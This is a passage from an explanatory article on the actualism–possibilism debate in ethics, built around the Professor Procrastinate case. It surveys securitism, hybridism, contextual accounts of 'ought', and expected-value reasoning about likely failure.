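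One of the two solutions Timmerman and Swenson offer actualists is to adopt Jackson and Pargetter's view that people also have a *lifetime* obligation to perform the best course of action they can over their whole lives. The professor ought to decline, but by declining he violates his lifetime obligation to accept and write, and actualists can blame him for that. This solution has two problems. The lifetime obligation requires the same course of action as possibilism, so if blame depends on it, actualists may face the problem about Larry as well. The professor also still has two conflicting duties. Jackson later said that the professor should be guided by the narrower duty, to decline, because it is the only one he can act on at the time. Timmerman and Swenson reply that most actualists won't want a duty that guides people into violating another duty.

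The second solution keeps a single duty and bases blame on earlier choices. Daisy has promised to attend a relative's birthday party but would rather play golf, so she takes a drug that makes her forget the promise. The next day she plays golf with a clear conscience. Many people think she is to blame for missing the party because she chose to take the drug. Similarly, actualists can blame the professor for declining, even though he is right to decline, if he became a procrastinator through years of choosing to put work off. They can't blame him if his procrastination isn't his own fault. Timmerman and Swenson admit that withholding blame may still seem wrong in a case like Gabi's, but they think it is much easier to accept once we stop assuming she is responsible for her bad character.

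Timmerman and Swenson treat blame for *outcomes* separately. Suppose John sees a child drowning but is too lazy to attempt a rescue, and the child drowns. Unknown to him, if he had started swimming, he would have remembered an appointment and freely turned back. John seems blameworthy for the death, but he wouldn't be if hidden sharks would have killed him on the way. Actualism seems to treat the two cases alike, since the child would have drowned in both even if John had jumped in. Timmerman and Swenson suggest that a person who understands the situation is to blame for a bad outcome if a certain sequence of acts would have prevented it. Given the person's beliefs, the first act must have been obligatory, and each later act must be one that would have become obligatory after the earlier ones. John believed he could save the child, so he ought to have jumped in, and then he ought to have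 kept swimming. With the sharks in the water, no sequence of acts would have saved the child.

Actualists can't use this principle to blame the professor if his friend gets a weaker review. The sequence that would have produced a better review starts with accepting, and according to actualism, someone who knows he won't write the review has no duty to accept. John is to blame because he didn't know he would turn back, whereas the professor knows he would fail. To blame the professor for the weaker review, actualists have to rely on his lifetime obligation or on the choices that made him a procrastinator.

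## Does it matter whether the agent can settle its later conduct now?

Actualists take the professor's failure to write the review as given, while possibilists disregard it. A third position takes the failure as given only if no decision he could make now would prevent it. Goldman moved to this position in 1978, in the paper that introduced Professor Procrastinate, after considering a case in which actualist advice leads to a car crash.

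### The driver in the tunnel

Jones is driving through a tunnel behind a slow-moving truck. Changing lanes there is illegal and would disrupt traffic, but she is going to do it anyway. She also has to choose whether to accelerate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy ranks the four combinations from best to worst.

| | Doesn't accelerate | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in her lane | Best: nothing goes wrong | Worst: she hits the truck |
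| Changes lanes | Third: serious disruption | Second: milder disruption |

Since Jones is going to change lanes, it seems she ought to accelerate, because that would disrupt traffic less. Now suppose she also isn't going to accelerate, whether or not she changes lanes. Then it seems she ought to stay in her lane, because that would be best at her present speed. Each piece of advice makes sense if we take one of her failings as given. But if she followed both, she would accelerate in her own lane and hit the truck.

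Goldman concluded that when we ask what an agent ought to do at a given moment, we shouldn't hold fixed anything she is freely doing at that moment. Jones controls her steering and her speed together, so she can choose among four combinations, and she ought to stay in her lane without accelerating. The earlier case of Green and White, the two drivers about to collide, is different because Green can't control White's steering.

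Decisions can raise the same problem. Suppose that if the professor accepted, he would do so by deciding to make a promise he meant to break, but that if he decided now to accept and write the review, he would do both. Under Goldman's 1976 principle, he ought to decline, because accepting would lead to an outcome worth 0. Applying the principle to decisions instead of acts doesn't help, since it may also be true that if he decided to accept, he would decide to accept and not write. He has to compare more specific decisions, and he ought to decide to accept and write, because that would lead to an outcome worth 10.

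### Two senses of "can"

This professor can settle today that he will write the review. Gifre, whose resolution to stop after one cookie would give way once he had tasted it, can't settle today how many he will eat. Goldman's two papers contain two accounts of ability, and only the second distinguishes these cases:

- In the first sense, the one possibilists use, each step towards the later act would be open to the agent once it had taken the steps before.
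- In the second sense, an agent can perform a later act if and only if it would do so if it now wanted to.

Gifre can eat just one cookie in the first sense but not in the second. Goldman came to prefer the second sense because instructions to do things that agents can do only in the first sense are of no practical use to them. A possibilist might answer, correctly, that Gifre could use the instruction "eat just one cookie" by opening the bag now and stopping later. But he has to decide now whether to open the bag, and the part about stopping doesn't help him decide.

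According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Jackson and Pargetter also treat the first sense as morally relevant, although they are actualists. Most other actualists choose the second sense or something close to it.

On Goldman's revised principle, an agent ought at a time t to carry out a course of action starting at t if and only if

- the agent has the ability at t, in the second sense, to carry it out, and
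- it is better than any other such course that the agent has the ability at t to carry out.

She compares courses of action that extend as far into the future as the agent can now intend, which may be well short of the end of its life. Each course has to specify everything the agent does at the first moment, so specifying only "accelerate" isn't enough in Jones's case.

A weakness of this account is that it relies on what agents would do if they wanted to. Some critics object that people don't directly control their desires, so what someone would do with different desires may be no evidence of what she can do.

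### Portmore's securitism

Douglas Portmore revised the test in his book *Commonsense Consequentialism* (2011). He calls a course of action "scrupulously securable" if it meets three conditions, which in plain words are these:

1. There are intentions and background attitudes, such as beliefs and desires, that would lead the agent to carry out the course if the agent had them now.
2. The agent has the capacity to have them now.
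3. The agent would have them if it knew the relevant facts and responded to them as it should.

The first condition doesn't require the agent to intend the whole course of action. For example, a new student may be able to secure a doctorate even though she can't yet intend to write about an idea she hasn't studied. The second condition resolves the worry about desires, since a desire the agent can't have doesn't count. The third excludes results that the agent could get only by thinking badly. Suppose a man would eat a healthy dinner at six instead of pizza only if he convinced himself at two that his life depended on it. He has no good reason to believe this, so at two he has no obligation to eat the healthy dinner.

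Securitism is the view that an act is permissible if and only if it belongs to at least one permissible course that the agent can secure. The act is obligatory if it belongs to all such courses. Jacob Ross has proposed a rival version, which differs mainly in what it implies for agents whose characters will change.

### Two procrastinators

In *Maximalism vs. Omnism about Permissibility* (2016), Portmore argues that the usual story about the professor leaves open whether a resolution today would get the review written. In his terms, the professor is "repressible" if responding properly to his reasons now, for instance by resolving to start as soon as the book arrived, would lead him to write the review. He is "irrepressible" if nothing he resolved today would lead him to write it.

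| View | He would write if he now resolved to, but won't resolve to | He wouldn't write whatever he now resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Simple actualism | Decline (6) | Decline (6) |
| Possibilism | Accept and write (10) | Accept and write (10) |
| Securitism | Accept, resolve to write, and write (10) | Decline (6) |

Portmore thinks the repressible professor clearly ought to accept, because he can ensure that he writes the review by accepting with the right resolution. In Portmore's view, the irrepressible professor has no more control today over whether he will write it than Portmore has over whether the next Congress will amend the US constitution. Accepting and writing is therefore not one of the professor's present options, so he ought to decline.

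The professor may also be able to settle his conduct with an act instead of a resolution. Portmore imagines that whenever the professor copies a colleague on an email accepting a job, he bets her $10,000 that he will do it. If he copied her, he would write the review. He doesn't want to make the bet, so if he accepted, he wouldn't copy her and wouldn't write the review. But he could accept and copy her, so he ought to do both.

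Portmore suspects that people disagree about the professor partly because they fill in the story differently. That may explain some of the dispute, but it can't explain all of it. Possibilists who know that no resolution the professor could make today would get him to write still say he should accept, and Portmore concedes that they won't share his view that writing is no longer an option for the professor.

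A person might also succeed by luck. In another of Portmore's cases, a golfer named Alejandro slices about half his tee shots however hard he tries not to. A demon will kill everyone if he tees off and slices, give everyone a tiny reward if he tees off without slicing, and do nothing if he leaves the game. Teeing off without slicing would be best, but Alejandro can't control whether he slices, so his only options are to leave or to tee off and try not to slice. He ought to leave. Even if he teed off and happened to hit the ball straight, Portmore would deny that hitting it straight had been one of his options.

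### Judging only complete options

Securitists still have to explain how the professor can be obligated to accept if accepting, considered by itself, would lead to the worst result. Portmore's answer applies to any act that an agent can perform in more than one way. In his example, Dr. Singh has a patient with a painful condition. If she injects him with two drugs at the same time, one with each hand, he will be cured. If she gives him only one, he will die, and if she gives him neither, he will live but remain in pain permanently. Out of a grudge, she is about to form the intention to kill him by giving him just one. If she responded properly to her reasons, she would give him both.

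The case brings out a conflict between three plausible claims:

1. When an option with the best consequences is also best in every other moral respect, the agent's permissible options are exactly those with the best consequences.
2. If an act is permissible, and the agent can't do it without doing something else, then doing that other thing is permissible too.
3. An act can have the best consequences even though something the agent must do in performing it would not.

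Giving both drugs has the best consequences, so it is permissible by the first claim. She can't give both without giving drug A, so giving A is permissible by the second claim. But if she gave A, she wouldn't give B, and the patient would die. So giving A is *not* permissible by the first claim.

Portmore keeps the other two claims and restricts the first to maximal options. An option is maximal if no other option includes it and adds anything morally relevant. Baking a pie isn't maximal, because one can bake a pumpkin pie, and neither is baking a pumpkin pie, because one can bake it and take it to a family dinner. Only maximal options are judged directly, by their consequences or whatever else matters on a given moral theory. Any other option is permissible if and only if it is part of a permissible maximal option. Giving drug A is therefore permissible because it is part of giving both.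 But not every way of giving it is permissible, just as a parent may feed her daughter, because she may feed her a nutritious meal, but may not feed her broken glass.

The result is consistent, but it makes "Dr. Singh ought to give drug A" true while she is preparing to give only drug A. On its own, that sentence would be terrible advice to her. Chappell, the actualist, gives a sensible account of such sentences in the blog post *Actualism and Complex Actions* (2009) and the exchange with Portmore below it. Portmore asks whether a driver should brake if she could brake and steer left, which would be very good, but would in fact brake and steer right, which would be very bad. Chappell replies that it depends on how she brakes. She should brake while steering left, and someone who asks only about braking has described only part of an option.

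Chappell applies this answer to steering because the driver controls it now, whereas a professor whose good intentions come to nothing doesn't now control whether he will write. So Chappell's actualism agrees with securitism about both procrastinators. Possibilists, like securitists, judge complete courses, and Portmore groups Feldman's and Zimmerman's theories with Goldman's 1978 theory and his own in this respect. Possibilists and securitists disagree only about which complete courses are available, which makes securitism hard to classify. In correspondence with Jean-Paul Vessel, one of its critics, Portmore suggested that securitism is a kind of possibilism with a new account of what an agent can do, while Vessel insists that it is a kind of actualism.

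### Equal control over both steps

Cohen and Timmerman (2016), in *Actualism Has Control Issues*, argue that simple actualism can't explain why some of an agent's failings affect her obligations and others don't. In their example, Suzy is a sadistic doctor whose patient, Sid, needs two shots. Two shots of a complete cure would give him a long and happy life, and two shots of a partial cure would give him half as many years. With any other combination, or no shots, he will die at once. If Suzy started the partial cure, she would finish it. If she started the complete cure, she would withhold the second shot. She is actually going to give him nothing.

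Actualists say that Suzy ought to give the first shot of the partial cure, even though she won't give any first shot. But they excuse her from starting the complete cure because she wouldn't give the second shot. Cohen and Timmerman stipulate that she now has exactly the same control over giving the first shot as over giving the second. If so, they argue, either both failings should affect what she ought to do now or neither should.

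An actualist can reply that only the second failing affects the consequences of starting the complete cure. Cohen and Timmerman agree that consequences matter, but deny that they settle the question when the consequence is another act that Suzy controls as fully as the first. They compare the actualist to someone who holds that only members of her own species have a certain moral status, and so applies a clear principle that rests on a morally irrelevant distinction.

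Cohen and Timmerman's argument seems right as long as the stipulation holds. If Suzy can settle now that she will give both shots of the complete cure, she has as much control as Jones, and it would be perverse to tell her to aim for only half a cure. But many procrastinators have much better control over accepting a review than over writing it. The argument gives no reason to ignore what they would do later, and Cohen and Timmerman don't claim that it does.

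Cohen and Timmerman suggest that actualists adopt a revised view, *intentional control actualism*. An act, or a set of acts, is under an agent's intentional control if the agent can now form intentions that would lead to it. The agent ought to do whatever is under its intentional control and would have better results than any incompatible alternative also under its control. If Suzy can now intend both shots of the complete cure and would follow through, she ought to give them. If she can settle only the first shot, she ought to start the partial cure. Cohen and Timmerman claim only that this view improves on ordinary actualism, not that it is true. They favour hybridism.

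### Intentions, beliefs and desires

Intentional control actualism gives the same verdicts as securitism about the two procrastinators. The views differ when a change of intention wouldn't be enough but a change of heart would. In a case that Cohen and Timmerman adapt from Ross, it is noon, and General Ripper will be able to press a button at 12:01 and again at 12:02. If he presses it both times, nothing will happen. If he never presses it, an innocent man named Idris will get a brief electric shock. If he presses it only once, Idris will get the shock and the world will be destroyed.

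Ripper dislikes Idris and so badly wants him to be shocked that, whatever Ripper intends at noon, he won't press the button at 12:02. If Ripper had decent attitudes at noon, he would press it both times. Portmore's test lets those attitudes count, so securitism implies that Ripper should press at 12:01. Given his actual attitudes, he wouldn't press again at 12:02, and the world would end. Intentional control actualism implies that he should not press the button.

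A securitist can reply that Ripper ought to both give up his malice and press the button twice, and that he doesn't meet this obligation by pressing it once while still hating Idris. But possibilists defend themselves in the same way when they say the professor ought to accept and write. Securitism was supposed to improve on possibilism by giving instructions the agent could make effective now.

So much depends on whether Ripper can change his attitudes now. Cohen and Timmerman think that people can change beliefs and desires only indirectly, for example by going over their evidence again, whereas a decision is directly up to them. In *Acts, Attitudes, and Rational Control*, Portmore argues that people have just as much control, in the sense that matters, over attitudes that respond to reasons as over voluntary acts. In *Maximalism and Rational Control* (2015), he says we exercise this control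 over beliefs, desires and intentions by recognising reasons and reacting to them. He doesn't mean that we can choose a belief at will. We hold people responsible for attitudes they never chose, such as a failure to feel contrite. But we can blame Ripper for his malice without supposing that he could get rid of it by 12:01.

Leonard Kahn raises a further worry in his review of Portmore's 2019 book *Opting for the Best*. Portmore explains someone's options by appeal to whether she can exercise her rational capacities properly. Kahn objects that we then need to know whether exercising them properly was an option for her, which is the kind of question the theory was meant to answer. Portmore could take this capacity as basic and explain other abilities in terms of it. But then securitism offers little help with someone like Ripper, because the difficult question about him is whether he has the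 capacity.

### Less is asked of the vicious

Possibilists object that securitism, like actualism, demands less of unreliable people. Vessel (2015), in *Against Securitism, the New Breed of Actualism in Consequentialist Thought*, argues that it makes morality radically more demanding for the virtuous than for the vicious. If the professor is irrepressible, securitism excuses him but not his diligent colleague. Vessel's other main objection is that securitism fails to recognise moral vice in a wide range of cases. Securitism implies that the irrepressible professor does nothing wrong when he declines, although only his laziness keeps him from doing better.

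In comments on the paper, Portmore suggested that Vessel compare people who would freely and knowingly act morally with people who wouldn't, instead of the virtuous with the vicious. Vessel answers that virtuous people might *be* those who generally act rightly when they know what is right. The diligent colleague has the heavier duty even on Portmore's wording.

Vessel also questions whether the irrepressible professor could sincerely intend to write a review that he knows he won't write. Portmore thinks the professor could if he were irrational enough. The answer matters because securitists decide what the professor ought to do partly by asking what would happen if he had that intention.

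According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Timmerman argued in 2015 that securitism can also require vicious acts. The murderer discussed earlier would kill ten people later unless he killed one now. If he could resolve now to kill no one and would keep to it, securitists, unlike simple actualists, require him to do that. But if no resolution or permissible change of attitude now would stop him later, they have to say that he ought to kill one person now, even though he would be able to spare the ten when the time came.

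Securitists reply that an agent should treat future conduct it can't secure now as it would treat other people's conduct. If a stranger were going to ignore the book, nobody would recommend sending it to him. They can add that unequal duties are common, since a strong swimmer may have a duty to attempt a rescue when a non-swimmer has none. But the non-swimmer couldn't make the rescue at any point, whereas the professor could write the review on any of the days he would put it off.

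## Can both verdicts be right?

"Decline" and "accept and write" both sound like good advice to the professor, but he can't follow both. Philosophers who have tried to keep both verdicts have to explain how they fit together. Some relate each verdict to a different set of options, while others rank the verdicts or distinguish two senses of "ought".

### Short options and long ones

Jackson and Pargetter (1986), in *Oughts, options, and actualism*, think that an ethical theory should always leave people able to fulfil all their duties. But they also hold that the professor ought to decline when the options are accepting and declining, and ought to accept and write when the options are the longer courses of action. He can't do both, so their own view seems to fail this test.

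He can't do both. But he has the duty to decline only because he wouldn't write, so his duties depend on what he does.

| What the professor does | Duty to decline | Duty to accept and write |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts and writes | He never had it | Fulfilled |
| Declines | Fulfilled | Violated |
| Accepts and doesn't write | Violated | Violated |

So the professor can fulfil all his duties, but only by writing the review. If he sensibly declines, he still violates the duty to accept and write. That may be an advantage of the view, because it explains what is wrong with declining out of laziness.

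### The gambler and the menu

Jackson and Pargetter also need a rule for choosing which options to compare. In one example, a man would kill if he didn't gamble, although he could go to work instead. Actualists value "not gambling" by what he would do, which is kill, so he supposedly ought to gamble. Philosophers call this the lumping problem because "not gambling" lumps going to work together with killing.

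The problem also arises in cases without murderers. *Inheritance*, Blumberg and Hawthorne's paper on the logic of "ought", describes a menu on which the beef and the tofu are fine but the chicken and the prawns are equally poisonous. Suppose you are going to order the prawns. Then not ordering the chicken will be no better than ordering it, so on the simple comparison it is false that you ought not to order the chicken.

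Jackson and Pargetter, quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), reply that evaluating options differs from selecting the right set of them. The right set depends on the question, and a man deciding how to spend his day surely needs to compare all three options. Most actualists do this from the start, comparing each act with every alternative separately, so they tell him to go to work.

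Even then, a single option may combine acts that the agent could separate. In a case from Cohen and Timmerman, Alice is at home and her neighbours hold loud parties. The best thing she could do is research, without killing anyone. In fact she would play video games, but if she decided to do research, she would also decide to kill the neighbours. It would be absurd to conclude that she shouldn't do research, since she can decide to do research and leave the neighbours alone. As with the driver in the tunnel, each option has to specify everything the agent would be doing at that moment.

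With both repairs, actualists no longer have to recommend gambling or forbid research. But the repairs don't settle whether the professor should choose from the short options or the long ones.

### What follows from "he ought to accept and write"?

Jackson and Pargetter deny that "the professor ought to accept and write" entails "the professor ought to accept." Blumberg and Hawthorne find evidence both for and against this view in how people talk. "He ought to accept" sounds false to many people who know the story, while "he ought to accept and write" sounds true. But "he has to accept and write, but he doesn't have to accept" sounds terrible, and it is hard to see why if the first half is true and "he has to accept" is false.

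Their solution is that the context of a conversation supplies a set of alternatives, and that "he ought to do A" is true if all the best alternatives in the set include his doing A. The professor's story supplies two sets:

- the short set: accept, or decline;
- the long set: accept and write, accept and not write, or decline.

Declining is best in the short set, and accepting and writing is best in the long one. Blumberg and Hawthorne add that "the agent ought to do A" fits a set only if every alternative in it settles whether the agent does A. "Accept" leaves open whether the professor will write, so "he ought to accept and write" doesn't fit the short set, and listeners switch to the long one. "He ought to accept" fits either set. Listeners normally use the short one because advice usually concerns what a person can control immediately, so the sentence sounds false. But if someone says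 "he ought to accept and write, so he ought to accept", listeners have already switched to the long set by the second half, and the inference sounds fine.

A pair of examples supports the claim about immediate control. You are an official of the country of Arun, which has negotiated treaties with two neighbours, Bethesda and Carmill. Signing both would bring prosperity, signing neither would change nothing, and signing only with Bethesda would lead to a ruinous war with Carmill. You detest Carmill's king, so if you must decide about Bethesda today and Carmill tomorrow, there is a decent chance you won't bring yourself to sign the second treaty. In that case, "you ought to sign with Bethesda" sounds wrong. But it sounds right if a single button would sign both treaties at once. These judgements come from Blumberg and Hawthorne and their informants, not a survey, but most readers will probably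 share them.

If they are right, the two verdicts about the professor can both be true as people ordinarily use the words. "He ought to accept and write" still entails "he ought to accept", as possibilists say, as long as the alternatives stay the same. Their account explains why a friend would say "decline", but we can't work out from a theory of what sentences mean which set of alternatives the professor should use when he decides.

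### First and second best

Another way to keep both verdicts is to rank them. Michael McKinsey, who according to Timmerman and Cohen called these cases a paradox, published a paper on the subject in 1979 titled "Levels of Obligation". If duties come in levels, the professor's first duty might be to accept and write, and his second, if he fails in the first, might be to decline.

In a ranking of his duties, declining is a lesser failure than accepting and not writing. But as with conditional obligations, he still needs to know whether he may act on the second duty merely because he expects to fail in the first.

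### One "ought" to judge by and one to act on

Hybridists answer that he should act on the second-best instruction now, while the best one remains the standard by which others may judge him. Timmerman and Cohen illustrate this with a variation on the case of Gabi, who would spend $500 on a games console tomorrow instead of donating it to save three lives. Suppose that the three people would die painlessly if she bought the console today but in agony if she bought it tomorrow. Nothing she intends today would get her to donate the money. She ought to save the three people, because she will be able to. But she also ought to buy the console today, because a painless death for them is the best result she can ensure now. They call this second "ought" *action-guiding*, meaning that following it minimises wrongdoing in her present circumstances.

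They admit that simply adding possibilism to actualism would be ad hoc, because the two obligations would be unrelated. They therefore offer two more careful versions.

On *Dual Obligations Hybridism*, both "oughts" are moral obligations, and one depends on the other:

- A *synchronic* obligation is to do the best of what the agent can ensure by its present intentions.
- A *diachronic* obligation is whatever the agent's synchronic obligation would be now if it had fulfilled all its earlier ones and had the moral character that would have resulted.

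If no resolution the professor could make today would get the review written, his synchronic obligation is to decline. But if a lifetime of doing his duty would have made him someone who could resolve today to write the review and keep to it, he also has a diachronic obligation to accept and write it. When we imagine him after such a lifetime, we change only his character and leave his skills and other capacities as they are.

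According to *Single Obligation Hybridism*, the professor has only one moral obligation, the possibilist one to accept and write. The other "ought" concerns what an agent has most practical reason to do. If the agent can now ensure that it will do its duty, it should do that. It may also do something better than duty requires, if that is reasonable. If it can ensure neither, it should do the least bad thing it can ensure. So the professor has most practical reason to decline, even though declining would be morally wrong.

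The two versions differ on what Timmerman and Cohen call an instant agent, one that comes into existence with a fully developed mind and no past. Suppose such an agent has the professor's character. It has never violated an obligation, so on the dual version both of its obligations are to decline. On the single version, it has the same obligation as the professor to accept and write, since it is just as able to. Timmerman and Cohen leave the choice between the two versions open. The dual version seems fairer to an agent that had no chance to become more reliable. But it makes a duty depend on speculation about the character someone would have had, and several characters may have been possible. Timmerman and Cohen suggest using the worst of these that is still better than the agent's actual character, which looks arbitrary.

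Another worry is that the dual version gives the professor two duties he can't fulfil together. Timmerman and Cohen reply that, at worst, his own earlier wrongdoing caused this dilemma. They add that if he did accept and write, he would have fulfilled his synchronic obligation too, because some of the would-facts would then have been different. Jackson and Pargetter say essentially the same about the duty to decline.

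Hybridism handles the cases that are hard for its rivals. Gabi can't escape her duty by being selfish, and nobody has to advise the jealous guest to attend a wedding where she will get drunk and kill pedestrians. Hybridism does less well on blame. Timmerman and Cohen suggest that people may be blameworthy for violating their possibilist obligation even when they follow the practical "ought". But Lazy Larry seems blameworthy for his evening of video games even if he goes on to do all that possibilism requires. To blame him, hybridists would have to say that people can also be blameworthy for violating the practical "ought".

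### Instructions that won't last

Cohen and Timmerman also argue for hybridism using a test from Jacob Ross. An instruction about a future act is nonratifiable if it is certain to be reversed before the time of the act, whatever the agent does in the meantime. They think that no acceptable theory gives such instructions, and that actualism and securitism both do.

Their example is Alice, who has an invitation to her ex-partner's wedding.

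| First choice | Best that Alice could do next | What she would do next |
|---|---|---|
| Accept and attend | Stay sober (20) | Get drunk (−20) |
| Decline and go home | Do research (15) | Play video games (5) |

Nothing Alice decides today would get her to stay sober or do research. The best course she can settle on today is to decline, go home and play video games, so securitism implies that she ought to do this. But once she is home, she will be able to settle whether she does research, so she ought to do it. If she goes to the wedding instead, she ought to stay sober. Either way, she will no longer be obligated to play video games by the time she could start.

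In Ross's case, Satanists are about to kidnap Sally and turn her into someone who will kill her child five years later. All she can settle now is whether she will use the less painful method. Securitists have to say that she is now obligated to kill her child by that method, although she will be obligated not to kill the child when the day comes. Ross tried to avoid this by requiring that, at every moment from now on, Sally do whatever is part of all the best options she can settle at that moment. Cohen and Timmerman reply that the present is one of those moments, so his rule still implies that she is obligated to kill.

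They think these reversals reveal a deeper problem. Suppose Alice is fully rational and knows she will have decisive reason not to play video games when the time comes. Then, they argue, she can't decide today to play them, so securitists would require a decision she can't make. Securitists could instead tell her to decide to decline and do research, but research isn't part of the best course that securitists think she can settle today.

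This is a serious problem for theories that prescribe the whole of the best course an agent can settle, but it doesn't seem to affect every form of actualism. Goldman's 1976 principle works forward one act at a time. It requires Alice to decline, because that would lead to 5 instead of −20, and then to do research, because 15 is better than 5. If she declines, nothing has to be reversed. Chappell, who thinks an agent's only obligation concerns what it can do now, can say that Alice ought to decline, and can leave the question of what she ought to do in the evening until then.

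The test also causes trouble for hybridism. Cohen and Timmerman say that the single-obligation version passes because a possibilist obligation never lapses while the agent keeps fulfilling her obligations, which is true of the obligation. But the practical "ought", which is supposed to guide Alice, depends on what she can ensure now, so it reverses. Today she has most practical reason to follow the course that includes video games, and this evening she will have most practical reason to do research.

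### Can deliberation end in two answers?

Kiesewetter (2018), who defends possibilism, raises a different objection in *Contrary-to-Duty Scenarios, Deontic Dilemmas, and Transmission Principles*, using an example from John Broome. You ought to see your doctor, which requires taking a day off work. You could go, but if you took the day off, you would stay at home feeling anxious and get nothing done. Actualists like Jackson and Pargetter say both that you ought to see the doctor and that you ought not to take the day off.

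Kiesewetter argues that this can't be the "ought" with which people conclude their deliberations about what to do. In outline:

1. Believing the truth about what you can do and ought to do can't by itself make you irrational.
2. It is irrational to believe that you ought to do something and not intend to do it. It is also irrational to intend two things that you believe you can't do together.
3. So if you believe that you ought to do each of two things and that you can't do both, these beliefs make you irrational whatever you intend.
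4. Therefore such beliefs can't all be true.

White (2016), in *Transmission Failures*, criticised an earlier version of this argument for relying on principles that we shouldn't accept without qualification. According to Kiesewetter, White holds that the conflicting beliefs are a response to irrationality and not its source, since you were already failing to intend what you knew you should do. Kiesewetter answers that the beliefs could be a response to one mistake and still force you into another.

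That answer seems right, which makes it hard to treat both of Jackson and Pargetter's verdicts as conclusions about what to do. But it doesn't show that the single conclusion has to be the possibilist one. Kiesewetter himself notes that Goldman's 1976 principle never gives conflicting obligations. Hybridists can also avoid conflicting conclusions, because they have the agent deliberate with only one of their two "oughts".

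Kiesewetter has a separate argument that if you ought to see the doctor, you ought to take the day off. It originally relied on the idea that a reason to do one thing is an equally strong reason against anything incompatible with it. He now accepts that this idea needs a restriction. If two ticket counters are equally good, being able to buy your ticket at one is no reason against buying it at the other. He thinks the argument still works for reasons you can't ignore without some loss, and your reasons to see the doctor and to write the review are both of this kind. But an actualist will ask why a reason to see the doctor should count in favour of taking the day off if you won't see the doctor even then.

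To explain why it seems right to go to work, Kiesewetter proposes that you also ought to make sure that, if you won't see the doctor, you don't take the day off. You can comply either by seeing the doctor or by going to work, so it doesn't follow that you ought to go to work. White objects that this obligation follows trivially from the duty to see the doctor, so it would exist even if a wasted day off did no harm. Kiesewetter replies, among other things, that the harm can still explain why this obligation is more important than the duty to see the doctor.

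### Sending a yes or a no

The professor has to send his friend one reply. On Jackson and Pargetter's view, the short set of options is saying yes or saying no, so he should say no, while recognising that he is failing in his duty to accept and write.

Hybridists would have him first ask whether he can settle today that he will write. If he can, he ought to accept in both senses of "ought". If he can't, he should decline. On the single-obligation version, he would still do wrong by declining, which might give him a reason to make amends, such as by helping his friend find another good reviewer.

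Kiesewetter's account implies that the professor ought to say yes and write the review. It also implies that he ought to make sure he doesn't say yes without writing it. This second obligation matters more, because having no review is worse than having one by a less able reviewer. If the professor is sure that he won't write the review, saying no is the only way he will comply with the more important obligation. Kiesewetter would still deny that the professor ought to say no, but would agree that the professor gets something right by doing so.

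## What changes when failure is only likely?

So far the professor has known that he wouldn't write the review. People are seldom this certain about what they will do. A professor with a poor record may think he has an even chance of writing it, and he still has to accept or decline the invitation.

### The break-even probability

Suppose that if the professor accepts, he will write the review with probability p and otherwise never write it. The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Let F be the value of finishing, D the value of declining and B the value of botching. The expected value of accepting is then

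pF + (1 − p)B.

Accepting and declining are equally good when this sum equals D. Solving for p gives the break-even probability:

p\* = (D − B) / (F − B).

If accepting and writing the review is worth 10, declining is worth 6, and accepting without writing it is worth 0, the break-even probability of writing is 0.6. Accepting has an expected value of 7 if the professor has a 70% chance of writing the review, which is better than declining, but only 5 if he has a 50% chance, which is worse.

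Now suppose a missing review would keep his friend from being promoted, so botching is worth −40. The break-even probability rises to 46/50, or 0.92. A professor who finishes nine reviews out of ten should accept when botching is worth 0 but decline when it is worth −40. If botching is worth −1,000, he should accept only if his chance of finishing is more than 99.6%.

But high stakes can also favour accepting. The professor should accept when his odds of finishing are better than (D − B) to (F − D), which compares what he would lose by botching with what he would gain by finishing. He needs odds better than 6 to 4 in the original case, and better than 46 to 4 if botching is worth −40. But if botching is worth 0 and an excellent review is worth 100 because it would make his friend's career, a chance of just over 6% is enough. A slim chance is also enough when declining is nearly as bad as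 botching.

This calculation assumes that the professor should be neutral about risk and that a review is either finished or worthless. It also requires him to estimate p, which usually falls as a task gets longer, and his estimate may be badly wrong.

Chance also undermines Jackson and Pargetter's claim that the professor would fulfil all his duties if he accepted and wrote the review. If he had only a 5% chance of writing it, accepting was a bad bet even if he did write it, as *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* points out. He therefore had a duty to decline, which he violated by accepting. According to the post, accepting and then writing the review against the odds would be good, but it isn't a duty.

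### Bad weather and laziness

Actualists and possibilists disagree about which chances belong in p, so they need to do more than find out how likely the professor is to finish.

Imagine two professors who each have a 50% chance of producing a review. One lives where storms often cut off the power for weeks, and the other procrastinates. Actualists value accepting at 5 for both and tell both to decline. Possibilists can agree about the first professor, since he can't control the weather. But the procrastinator can write the review, so possibilists value accepting at 10 for him and tell him to accept.

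Decision theorists draw such problems as trees that branch at chance points, where something outside the agent's control determines what happens, and at choice points, where the agent decides. They average the values of the branches at a chance point, weighted by probability, and a possibilist looks for the best branch at a choice point. Actualists treat the professor's later laziness as if it were a chance point, while possibilists treat it as a choice point. Neither side has miscalculated, so a better estimate of p wouldn't settle the dispute.

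Schwenkler and Bierson, in *Rules, Rights, and Hedges*, argue that people may often take their own likely failures into account, just as they may with other people's. They call this "hedging". They argue that likely failure weakens the case for an ambitious choice because it makes the hoped-for good less likely and may cause further harm, such as a long delay before the book gets any review. So they think it wise for the professor to consider his unreliability before he answers the invitation.

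But suppose he has already accepted, and then a more interesting project comes along that he is more likely to finish. Schwenkler and Bierson think he clearly can't drop the review, even if the expected values favour doing so. They hold that a promise rules out certain reasons for breaking it, rather than just being weighed against them. It doesn't rule out every reason. Someone with a gambling addiction who has promised to attend a friend's anniversary party, and then learns that it will be at a Las Vegas casino, may stay away to protect his family's savings. Schwenkler and Bierson call their view a moderate actualism.

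This sensibly limits the break-even formula, which would otherwise let people abandon their promises whenever something safer turned up. It is less likely to persuade a possibilist about the original case, because the professor hasn't promised anything yet and the argument there rests mainly on the intuition that hedging is wise.

### Zimmerman's possibilism for uncertain agents

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Zimmerman defended a version of possibilism in 2006 that ranks options by the expected value of the acts an agent can intentionally perform. He later developed this approach, hoping to combine the logical advantages of possibilism with better verdicts about particular cases.

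Littlejohn's *Critical Notice Living with Uncertainty* discusses the kind of case that led Zimmerman to make obligation depend on evidence. A doctor can give a patient drug B, which would partially cure him (value 40). Of drugs A and C, one would cure him completely (50) and the other would kill him (−100), but she can't tell which is which. She knows that B isn't the best drug, yet she should surely give it. Guessing between A and C has an expected value of −25. By the break-even formula, guessing would have a higher expected value than giving B only if her chance of guessing correctly were more than 93%.

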